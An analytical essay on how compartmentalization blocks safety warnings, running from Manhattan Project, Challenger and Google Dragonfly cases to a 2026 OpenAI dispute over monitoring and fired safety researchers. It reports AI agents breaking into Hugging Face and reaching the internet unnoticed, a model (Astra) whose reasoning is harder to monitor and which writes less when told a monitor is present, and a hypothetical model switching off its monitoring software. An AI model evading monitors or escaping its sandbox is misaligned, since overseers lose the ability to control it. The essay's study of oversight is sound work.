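The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, compartmentalized information strictly at some sites and much less at another. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, workers separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the far more common uranium-238. Physicists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalled what happened when one of them visited Oak Ridge.

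Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. Those under them didn't know what they were making, and the Army didn't want them to know. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the Oak Ridge staff never got the measurements right. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see what they were doing, and the Army eventually let him.

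Segrè saw workers at the plant wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. When they said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode, and the question plainly astonished them. According to Feynman, the Army took this as proof that it should never have let any information reach the staff, because the staff were now upset.

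The Army had considered safety, and it knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium, so perhaps a hundredth of that amount can start a chain reaction in water. The radiation from such a reaction can kill people nearby.

The workers saw the containers every day, which was the first step from problem to correction. They failed at the second step, recognising the danger, because nobody had told them what the material could do. Their q was close to zero, and a thousand more workers with the same instructions would have added nothing. Segrè recognised the danger almost at once, but only because he had come about the measurements. The Army's calculation may have made matters worse, because anyone who asked about safety could truthfully have been told that somebody had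 already checked.

Los Alamos then worked out how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. He found more dangers than Segrè had, including a large lot of boxes just across a wall from another lot. The remedies, adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and spacing the boxes further apart, were simple enough to write down as rules.

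The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the rules without the physics. Feynman answered that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand". On instructions from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, he added that the laboratory would otherwise accept no responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Once the staff understood neutrons, they set up small groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

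Feynman told this story decades later to get laughs and made himself its hero, so he probably improved the dialogue. His point about rules is still a good one. The rules covered the dangers he and his colleagues had found, but people who understood the reason for the rules could recognise a danger nobody had listed.

An AI lab could make a similar mistake with the engineers who maintain its test environments. If they don't know what a new model can do, they will make the environments secure enough only for the previous model. The lab could tell them about the new model's abilities without revealing how it trained the model, much as Feynman could explain slow neutrons without explaining the design of the bomb.

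### The colloquium at Los Alamos

University scientists elsewhere on the Manhattan Project knew only their own part of the work, and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wanted the same policy inside Los Alamos. Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, thought the policy would prevent the laboratory from coordinating with the rest of the project, and he resigned in April 1943. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, quotes Condon's complaint that it left Oppenheimer to do the job "with three hands tied behind your back".

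The following month Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium where scientists from every division discussed one another's work. Groves objected that this was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it could make the laboratory more secure, because staff who understood the project would understand the need for secrecy. Groves allowed the meetings for the sake of morale and unity but forbade discussion of production schedules or of work at other laboratories.

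In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Ben Diven, a physicist who attended, remembered an audience of hundreds. He said group leaders usually described what they were working on and where they were stuck, and very often a useful idea came from someone outside the group. Haskell Sheinberg, another veteran, said speakers always ended by naming their major problems and asking who could help. The meetings gave staff a regular time for the third step, testing a worry with colleagues.

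The colloquium was less open than its reputation suggests. The historian David Kaiser told the foundation that people needed a certain level of training to attend. Kaiser also thinks the bomb project could not have succeeded without such meetings, but this is hard to prove because there was no second Los Alamos without them to compare it with. The veterans' stories are about technical problems that outsiders helped to solve, and they would naturally remember those better than the evenings when nobody had a useful suggestion.

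Feynman gives a more measurable example. The Army had recruited young men with engineering ability to run calculations on IBM machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, the group finished nine problems in three months, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. They also now knew that higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy, so they could presumably spot a nonsensical result more easily.

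Two other changes may also have contributed to the ninefold improvement. Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who had become so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising, and the group learned to run several problems at once. Feynman's story doesn't show how much of the gain came from telling them.

Employees also used the laboratory's open meetings to warn about security. At each one, Feynman stood up and said that the filing cabinets holding the bomb's secrets had poor locks. When Edward Teller answered that he kept his most important papers in a desk drawer, Feynman left the meeting and emptied the drawer from underneath. The laboratory later bought cabinets with combination locks, and Feynman learned to open those too.

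Groves had a point, however. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist at Los Alamos and a friend of Feynman's from his dormitory, was a spy who drove secrets to Santa Fe. He would have known a good deal about the bomb even without a colloquium, and it is hard to say how much more he learned from his colleagues' open talk. The laboratory relied mainly on a fence around the site and censorship of the mail, which did little against somebody who belonged inside.

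### Structural secrecy and the *Challenger*

Even when nobody restricts access to information, people in an organisation can make decisions without knowing something a colleague already knows. This happens because specialists, departments and levels of management each pass on only part of what they know as work moves between them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy.

Her case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had objected in a teleconference that the cold forecast for the morning might affect the seals, but NASA's managers went ahead with the launch.

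The presidential commission on the Challenger accident portrayed managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan began her research with the same view. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that actions the commission had called rule violations fully complied with NASA's rules. Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* how she came to see the accident as a mistake rather than misconduct. Over years of flights with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers had come to treat the damage as acceptable, a process she named the normalization of deviance.

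The engineers did speak up, so fear of speaking can't be the whole explanation. Psych Safety, a website summarising workplace safety research, partly blames the organisation's structure for the failure, because the relevant information never came together in one place. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a review on an American patient-safety site, describes knowledge scattered among silos, a problem made worse by a tendency towards secrecy within them.

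During the teleconference, the Thiokol team in Utah asked for a short private discussion. Without seeking the engineers' agreement, their senior managers decided to withdraw the advice against launching, and people listening at the launch site didn't know how the decision had come about, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The engineers' evidence had also looked weak, because hot gas had leaked past a seal on a warm day as well as on cold ones. The statistician Edward Tufte later argued that data on all the O-rings would probably have changed the decision. It is unclear how much of that data anyone had collected in one place by the time of the decision.

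Deliberate compartmentalization makes such failures more likely, but an open lab can have them too. An employee with access to 10,000 documents will read very few of them, and if two facts matter only in combination, access to both helps only if someone reads both.

Vaughan described a related danger in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. When a company divides up its work, employees can each do something legitimate and together commit a violation that some of them know nothing about. At an AI lab, one team might give a model network access because it believes another team is monitoring the model, while the second team reduces its monitoring because it believes the model has no network access. If a need-to-know rule keeps the teams from reading each other's plans, the mistake may last until the model finds that it has network access with reduced monitoring.

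### Silence and having nothing to say

Research on employee silence mostly concerns the fourth step, when somebody has a concern and decides whether to raise it. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect staff, distinguishes silence from "low voice", though the two look the same to an executive. A silent employee consciously withholds a concern, while one with low voice seldom says anything, possibly because she has nothing to say.

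Compartmentalization keeps employees silent mainly because they don't know about a project, not because they are afraid to complain about it. A chief executive who hears no complaints may then conclude that nothing is wrong. A promise to protect people who speak up won't help these employees, who need information about the project.

*I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes people who keep quiet about a concern out of fear from those who would like to speak but expect nothing to change. It also describes a "deaf effect", in which the organisation neither hears nor acts on the concerns people raise. Seeing a warning ignored can give employees less reason to give the next one. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists routine failure to respond among the management practices that produce silence, along with treating dissent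 as disloyalty when deciding on promotions.

A company investigating leaks can easily mistake dissent for disloyalty, because an employee who asks awkward questions about a secret project may look much like one who is collecting material for a reporter.

Silence is common even in companies with no unusual secrets. *Workplace suspicion, knowledge hiding, and silence behavior* cites interviews at an American high-technology corporation in which about half the employees felt uncomfortable speaking up. Silence is more likely to prevent a warning when fewer people are informed. Suppose each informed person at a lab has a 2% chance of noticing a problem, and half of those who notice it say nothing. Silence then lowers the chance of a warning from more than 99% to 95% in a group of 300, and from 45% to 26% in a group of 30.

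Much of this research relies on self-reports, a method that *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* sharply criticizes. One bad experience the week before a survey may influence employees' answers about how often fear has kept them quiet. The studies are better evidence that silence happens, and of the usual reasons for it, than of how often it would happen at an AI lab.

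### When fewer people may do better

The warning formula assumes that each person's q stays the same no matter how many others are informed. There are good reasons to doubt this, and some of them favour small groups.

Someone who sees a problem along with 299 colleagues may assume that one of them has already reported it, which psychologists call the bystander effect. This could cancel out the larger group's advantage. If each member of the group of 300 were a tenth as likely to speak up as each member of the group of 30, both groups would have the same 26% chance of producing a warning. If the drop were less than tenfold, the larger group would still be more likely to produce one. The classic experiments put strangers in a staged emergency that lasted minutes, so they are a loose guide to the behavior of engineers who may discuss a technical doubt for weeks. A lab can reduce the effect without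 shrinking the group by making a named person responsible for checking.

People may speak more freely in a small group whose members trust one another. *Investigating voice in action teams*, a review of research on teams such as surgical staff and flight crews, calls differences in authority, such as that between a first officer and a captain, a significant barrier to speaking up. Large meetings can make this worse. When the physicist Niels Bohr visited Los Alamos, his son told Feynman, he found that other scientists agreed with everything he said. He had noticed that Feynman, a young man at the back, would tell him when an idea was crazy. On Bohr's next visit, his son telephoned Feynman, and they tried out their ideas on him early in the morning before calling in the senior people.

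But Bohr could pick Feynman out only because Feynman had been in the room. A lab that informs only 30 people from the start has to know in advance who will argue. It may well choose people who get along with the project's leader.

Trust can also discourage people from speaking up. *Too Close to Speak Up?* proposes that closer ties within a group encourage its members to speak up only to a certain point, beyond which they may hold back to avoid embarrassing a colleague or damaging a friendship. Employees on a secret project may be particularly prone to this because they can't discuss their work with anyone else and depend on one another for company as well as advice.

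Informing more people can also produce more false alarms. An employee who knows only some of the facts may object to something that the rest would explain. Suppose that each informed person has a 5% chance of raising a mistaken concern about a new model and a 1% chance of raising a real one. A group of 300 would produce about 15 false alarms and three good warnings, which a safety team could probably sort through. A group of 3,000 would produce about 150 false alarms and 30 good warnings about the same problem. The team might start to skim them and miss the only warning about a different problem.

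Outsiders' objections aren't necessarily careless, though. *Dual cognitive pathways to voice quality* links speaking up often with improvising, and speaking up rarely with working ideas out more fully. The study is about how often people speak, not how much they know, but someone from another department who objects once in two years has probably thought the objection through first.

Keeping people informed also takes time. HyperloopTT, a company developing high-speed transport in tubes, relied on contributors who mostly had other main jobs. *Hyperloop transportation technologies* reports that the company's senior leaders said they compartmentalized information partly because they feared theft and partly because newcomers would ask others for background instead of getting work done. Many contributors thought they should be allowed to know everything. A large AI lab would have the same difficulty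 if it expected every employee to follow every project. It can avoid most of this difficulty by letting employees read about a project without promising to explain it.

These objections weaken the case for informing everybody, but they don't justify informing as few people as possible. A few hundred engineers from different teams would be too many for a frank conversation. They could still read the plans, while a smaller group with a duty to object met in private.

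### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees completed the first four steps. They emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, warning that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published that September, executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

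The newspaper saw the messages, which makes this much better evidence than a recollection. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took any report or concern seriously, had internal channels for raising safety issues and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The Times, which noted that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other cases in which its models had reached the internet without permission and nobody had noticed, which is the kind of gap the two employees had described.

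They knew enough to identify the weakness and reached people with the power to fix it, so access wasn't the obstacle. Whether more informed colleagues would have helped depends on why the executives said no. Suppose each warning has an independent 50% chance of persuading them. With 300 informed people and a q of 0.01, the chance that at least one warning succeeds is about 78%, because a later warning may work where the first did not. If instead the executives have already decided to refuse in half of all cases and would accept any warning in the other half, repeating a warning doesn't help, and the chance is about 48%.

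OpenAI looks closer to the second pattern. Executives with a release date to meet have a reason to reject any warning that would cause delay, whoever gives it. The Times also reports that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that executives dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly, so the two emails were not isolated. Objections from more employees, made in front of colleagues, might have been harder to dismiss, but nothing in the Times report suggests that the executives doubted the facts.

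Outsiders had similar trouble. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, said his team reported a serious ChatGPT flaw through OpenAI's official programme and the report languished. It reached the right engineers only after he wrote to friends at the company and to Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, all of whom responded quickly. An employee on a secret project may have fewer such friends, or at least fewer with whom she is allowed to discuss the project.

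In the older complaints that The Indian Express described, employees instead wanted OpenAI to restrict access to internal systems, including a monorepo in which too many people could see too much. Some of them presumably knew about this problem because they had access to the monorepo themselves.

Executives eventually responded. In September 2026, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised.

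## When safety reviewers are outside the informed group

A few skilled safety reviewers can do more to produce a warning than dozens of ordinary project members, but only if they know about the project and can ask someone about what they find. Compartmentalization can prevent this in four ways. Reviewers may not know that a project exists, may learn about it too late to change it, may not be allowed to discuss it with colleagues, or may be allowed to discuss it with colleagues but not with anyone outside the company.

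| What goes wrong | What the reviewer can still do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the project exists | Nothing | A complete list of projects that reviewers can see |
| She learns about it too late | Object, when changing course has become expensive | A review before the main spending begins |
| She may not consult colleagues | Judge alone | Clearance for a second reviewer |
| She may not consult outsiders | Ask people who have the same employer and often the same blind spots | Clear rules on what she may tell whom |

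A safety reviewer who objects to a model's design before training may delay planning by a few weeks. If she first hears about the design a week before launch and objects then, she has to ask executives to shelve a finished model.

Public disputes probably underrepresent projects that reviewers never discovered, because reviewers can't object to being excluded from a project they don't know about.

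### Google's Dragonfly

In 2017 Google began work on a censored version of its search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Ryan Gallagher revealed the project in The Intercept in August 2018 and reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it.

Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who worked on the privacy review before leaving Google in 2017, later spoke to Gallagher on the record. The reviewers feared the Chinese authorities could use the search engine to monitor people. According to Gallagher's sources, Google's China head Scott Beaumont kept members of the security and privacy teams out of important meetings and tried to sideline their review. One unnamed source said the project's leaders most feared internal opposition because it could slow the work.

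Google replied that Dragonfly was exploratory, that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers, and that it would not launch any product without a full privacy review. Both accounts may be accurate. A company can consult an engineer about encryption and still keep her out of the meeting where executives decide what data to collect. Dragonfly never reached that full review, so nobody knows how much influence reviewers would have had over a nearly finished product.

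The clearest failure concerned searches that people typed into 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying these searches. The privacy staff would normally have reviewed such a use, but Gallagher reported in December 2018 that they had learned about it from his articles. They confronted the executives responsible, and Google told the engineers to stop using the data. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

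In this case the company's own reviewers found out through a press leak, and without it they would have learned even later, if at all. Leaks are a poor substitute for telling reviewers directly, because reporters publish what readers will find interesting, and that may not include a badly designed database.

### One lawyer for a surveillance programme

The American government restricted access to the President's Surveillance Program much more tightly. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept certain international communications without a warrant. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified that it was lawful. The inspectors general of five agencies published an unclassified report on the programme in July 2009.

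The White House controlled which Justice Department lawyers could know about the programme. Until May 2003, it had cleared only three people in the department, not counting the FBI: John Ashcroft, the attorney general; James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the government what it may lawfully do. Yoo wrote the legal opinions that supported the programme. The White House had not cleared Jay Bybee, who ran the office and would normally have supervised such work.

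Bybee couldn't review opinions on a programme he wasn't allowed to know about. Ashcroft knew about the programme and had to certify it, but he couldn't ask his own deputy for advice because the White House wouldn't clear the deputy.

After Yoo left, Patrick Philbin took over the work and found that the opinions did not accurately describe some of what the programme did. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the office in October 2003, came to share his doubts. In March 2004 the department refused to certify the programme, several senior officials prepared to resign, and the president changed parts of the programme.

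The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on a single lawyer without the usual review of his work was inappropriate and contributed to a legal analysis that was at least factually flawed. The case is unusually good evidence of what happens when a reviewer works alone, because investigators could read the opinions and interview many of the people involved. But it doesn't fully show whether the problem was having only one lawyer or which lawyer was chosen. Philbin might have noticed the errors working alone, and a second lawyer who shared Yoo's views might have missed them.

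Whoever controls a short access list also chooses the reviewer. A White House could have got a particular answer by clearing a lawyer likely to give it, but it could also have ended up with the same list if it only wanted secrecy.

### What Astra writes down

At OpenAI in 2026, at least some safety researchers knew about the model designs that worried them. Their dispute with the company was largely about which outsiders they could discuss such designs with, and how.

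In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explained that this can work because training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning if the lab rewards its results but never how the reasoning reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called such monitoring a "unique opportunity" for AI safety, but conceded that it would miss some misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led that paper before they joined OpenAI, and their co-authors included Pachocki and Jasmine Wang, then at the UK AI Security Institute. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the other three, whom the company later dismissed, had therefore publicly agreed that labs should study and try to preserve this kind of monitoring.

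They had more reason to disagree about Astra. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a conventional language model passes information through its layers once before writing each token, which is a word or part of one. Astra instead uses recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one so the model can repeat some layers before it writes. A model that uses its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. But it can also do more of its thinking without leaving a written record.

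OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's chain of thought. In one of its tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately less, according to Gizmodo. In an independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Odds differ from probabilities, so if the other model succeeded 10% of the time, Astra would succeed about 49% of the time.

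These results don't show how much of the decrease came from recurrent depth. Pachocki gave other causes, including that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company has to supervise, and that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without any written reasoning. He said the number of steps in Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics worried more about later models, since a company that gains from looping layers twice may try looping them ten times.

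OpenAI added that most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came from tests in which it had told the model to try. It had found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considered Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. This is reassuring about Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't address the objection that bad behaviour may be harder to detect in a later model.

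### Two dozen people in a Slack channel

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki, according to Hindustan Times. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

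Balesni, at least, was well inside the informed group. He could raise a concern with the person who directed the company's research, and he had colleagues to develop it with. A channel of two dozen people is small for a company of thousands, but it avoids the isolation that Ashcroft faced. Nobody has published the channel's membership, and it is unclear whether the safety staff who tested Astra were in it or when they learned about Astra's design.

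It is also unclear how early OpenAI's formal overseers got involved. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office asked the company when it had told the board's Safety and Security Committee about its agents' break-ins, and whether it had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The office also asked what OpenAI had done to assess whether recurrent depth would affect oversight of its agents. If the committee learned about that design only when it reviewed the finished model, its members would have had the same difficulty as Google's privacy staff.

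Balesni needed more than internal access because he was working on a commitment for the whole industry. A promise by OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to build opaque models. He later wrote that work on such a commitment meant talking to third parties daily. He said OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

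Removing secrets from a proposal about architecture is hard because the topic alone can reveal them. If an OpenAI researcher suddenly starts campaigning against looped layers, an outsider can guess that OpenAI is using or considering them, even if the proposal doesn't mention the company's models.

A company can sometimes report a figure instead of describing its model's design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) recommends that companies regularly report their models' opaque serial depth, roughly how many successive steps of computation a model can perform without writing anything people can read. Outside scientists could compare the figure across models and ask why it had risen. Redwood wrote that outsiders could check the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture, provided employees also had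 a way to report problems to them. But the company would still have to disclose some intellectual property, and employees would have to be willing to talk.

Korbak's outside contacts concerned a different subject, METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, for which he was OpenAI's main technical contact. Limits on what METR could see caused friction. Korbak told colleagues that METR might not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

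Greenblatt was thus helping to investigate OpenAI while campaigning publicly for limits on model designs. An OpenAI employee could have had good reason to discuss the logs with him but no permission to discuss Astra's architecture. Someone who later saw only that the two had exchanged messages couldn't tell which subject they discussed.

### The Astra story and the leak investigation

On 1 September, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a story based on a leak about Astra's new technique. OpenAI released Astra to its first customers two days later and disclosed in its safety documentation that the model was harder to monitor. The leak therefore made the safety finding public only slightly sooner. It probably mattered more because it linked the finding to a technique, which was the part a rival could use.

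Pachocki disputed the report on X but also said he worried about starting an industrywide race towards models that nobody could monitor. He disclosed a fact about the architecture himself when he compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, presumably with the authority to do so. An employee who had given the same figure to an outside researcher without permission might have broken the rules.

Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff the company was investigating the leak. Its security team summoned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. Greenblatt denies being the source and said he never shares confidential information with reporters. OpenAI reportedly has tools for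 tracing leaks, which may have helped it choose whom to question, though The Decoder did not connect them to this case.

About a week later, around the start of October, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

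Few public episodes tie a press leak so closely to action against staff at an AI lab. OpenAI responded by investigating and dismissing employees. It may also have closed channels or cleared fewer people for work on architecture, but nobody has reported this. The dismissals removed at least one person from the informed group, Balesni, who had been arguing for more outside scrutiny of model designs.

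### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data handled company research. The spokesperson added that safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust, and that colleagues can't work together without that trust.

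On 9 October, after the researchers had published a letter, OpenAI posted a note from its research leaders, and Financial Express printed it. The leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said that debates about safety happened at OpenAI every day and were often highly critical. They also said they had championed the three researchers' voices and were "deeply sad" about the outcome.

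OpenAI told NPR that the three fired employees had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

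The company has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, when they did it or who received it. It said it generally keeps employment matters private, a normal and often considerate policy. It may also want to avoid drawing attention to the secret it was protecting. But without those details, nobody outside the company can check the most serious part of its account.

### The researchers' account

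The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and deny being The Information's source. They say OpenAI gave each of them reasons only orally, and the reasons differed.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
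| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

Wang said her phone's mail app combined the executive's inbox with hers, so she couldn't tell the two apart. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. That leaves its objection unclear, since Wang says she didn't pass on the email's contents and reported the mistake at once.

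Korbak's accounts of OpenAI's complaint differed slightly. In his 8 October post, he wrote that OpenAI had mentioned only his communication with METR and given no details. He told the Wall Street Journal that the company had cited contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", and he and Balesni both said that it had cited disappearing messages. These statements are compatible if the messages were those he exchanged with METR's contractor on Signal, but his post left out a detail that would have helped readers understand the complaint.

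According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said that they had coordinated their outside communication with board members and top executives, and that Balesni kept his managers informed. OpenAI could have approved the conversations and still objected to how the researchers conducted them, such as which app they used.

All three believe the stated reasons were pretexts. Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes the company dismissed him for this. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He later allowed for a less sinister explanation, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over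 Signal chats* quotes his wish that it had been merely "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism from these employees. In public posts collected by the newsletter thezvi, Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and happy that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI had wanted to punish criticism, it could have acted sooner. But its tolerance may have ended when the criticism concerned the design of its flagship model, or when the Hugging Face investigation made its critics more influential.

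The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because they could have helped clear the researchers or given OpenAI its best evidence that they sent Greenblatt a secret. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If so, many of his colleagues may have used it too, and when many people break a rule, a company can choose whom to punish. OpenAI hasn't said whether it dismissed anyone outside the safety teams for using Signal.

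Safety researchers are also especially likely to be suspected after a leak about safety. Investigators would look for people who knew about the architecture, thought it was dangerous and talked to outsiders. Good safety researchers often fit all three descriptions, whether or not they leaked anything. This may be an innocent explanation for why all three people dismissed were safety researchers, but it also means a leak investigation can threaten safety work without anyone intending it to.

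The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. They could have broken the rules and also been retaliated against, because an executive who was tired of a critic could welcome a genuine violation. Understanding AI points out that OpenAI would have a strong incentive to deny retaliation whether or not it had happened, so the remaining employees can learn little from the denial alone.

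The episode is firmer evidence that internal access and permission to consult outsiders are separate. Balesni could reach the chief scientist and a board member, yet he says he lost his job for talking too much to outside safety organisations. The episode doesn't show how often OpenAI keeps safety reviewers away from projects altogether, whether Astra's safety review missed anything, or whether the researchers' proposal would have made the model safer.

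### The letter's recommendations

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from those partnerships.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
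- It should continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and the rest of the field.

They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They said that OpenAI's policies had developed over the course of the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was following them when he communicated with evaluators.

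A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The research leaders wrote publicly that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with such groups. They agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. The researchers had also written that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. OpenAI could support an industrywide commitment while continuing to build such models until its competitors signed one. Wang responded to the company's agreement by saying, "Let's see how that pans out."

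The research leaders' note set out no rules for outside contact. Writing some would take fairly little effort and would be useful even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely correct. Korbak says his trouble was about how he communicated and Balesni says his was about how much, so a rule that only named approved organisations wouldn't have helped either of them. Employees would need to know which subjects they may discuss and on which app. Strict rules might reduce contact with outsiders, but a cautious employee who has to guess what is allowed may avoid it altogether.

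### Whether colleagues became afraid

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand, he was in a dispute with the company, and he named no one. The newsletter thezvi noted that current employees had not commented on the dismissals. Their silence is consistent with fear, but they may also have known that the company had good reasons for the dismissals or preferred not to discuss colleagues in public.

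Fear would be a reasonable reaction even if OpenAI had acted properly. Employees saw the company dismiss three safety researchers on the same day for reasons it wouldn't explain, so they couldn't tell which conduct to avoid. More detail would have helped them, although it might have been unfair to the researchers or disclosed something confidential.

The loss of experienced reviewers adds to the effect. Suppose a project has five safety reviewers, each with a 20% chance of noticing and raising a particular problem. The chance of at least one warning is 67%. If three leave and nobody replaces them, it falls to 36%. If the remaining two also become half as likely to speak up, it falls to 19%. These figures are illustrative. OpenAI can hire new reviewers, but they will take time to learn where the company's problems are.

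Wang was particularly worried that employees would be too afraid to tell outside auditors "what's really going on". OpenAI had promised these auditors a place inside the company. The auditors would still need employees to tell them which of the many projects and logs to examine closely, and Korbak had been the person METR could ask.

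## Giving reviewers access while keeping secrets

An outside auditor has to learn things that a lab hides from most of its own employees. A lab can allow this and still protect its most valuable secrets by restricting access by type of information. It can then share safety findings more widely than model weights or technical secrets from the same project.

### Restricting information by kind

Suppose a lab trains a model with a new method, and in 3 test runs out of 1,000 the model switches off the software that monitors it. The lab can store the weights where almost nobody can copy them and share the method only with people on a clearance list. It can share the test result with all the safety staff and the engineers who build test environments, because they need to know what the model may try, whatever method produced it. It can also publish a shorter version of the result.

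Whoever writes the shorter version has to leave out the method without making the result look better than it was. Readers can't check this because they can't see what was left out, so the lab needs a reviewer who has read both versions and is free to say publicly whether the shorter one is fair.

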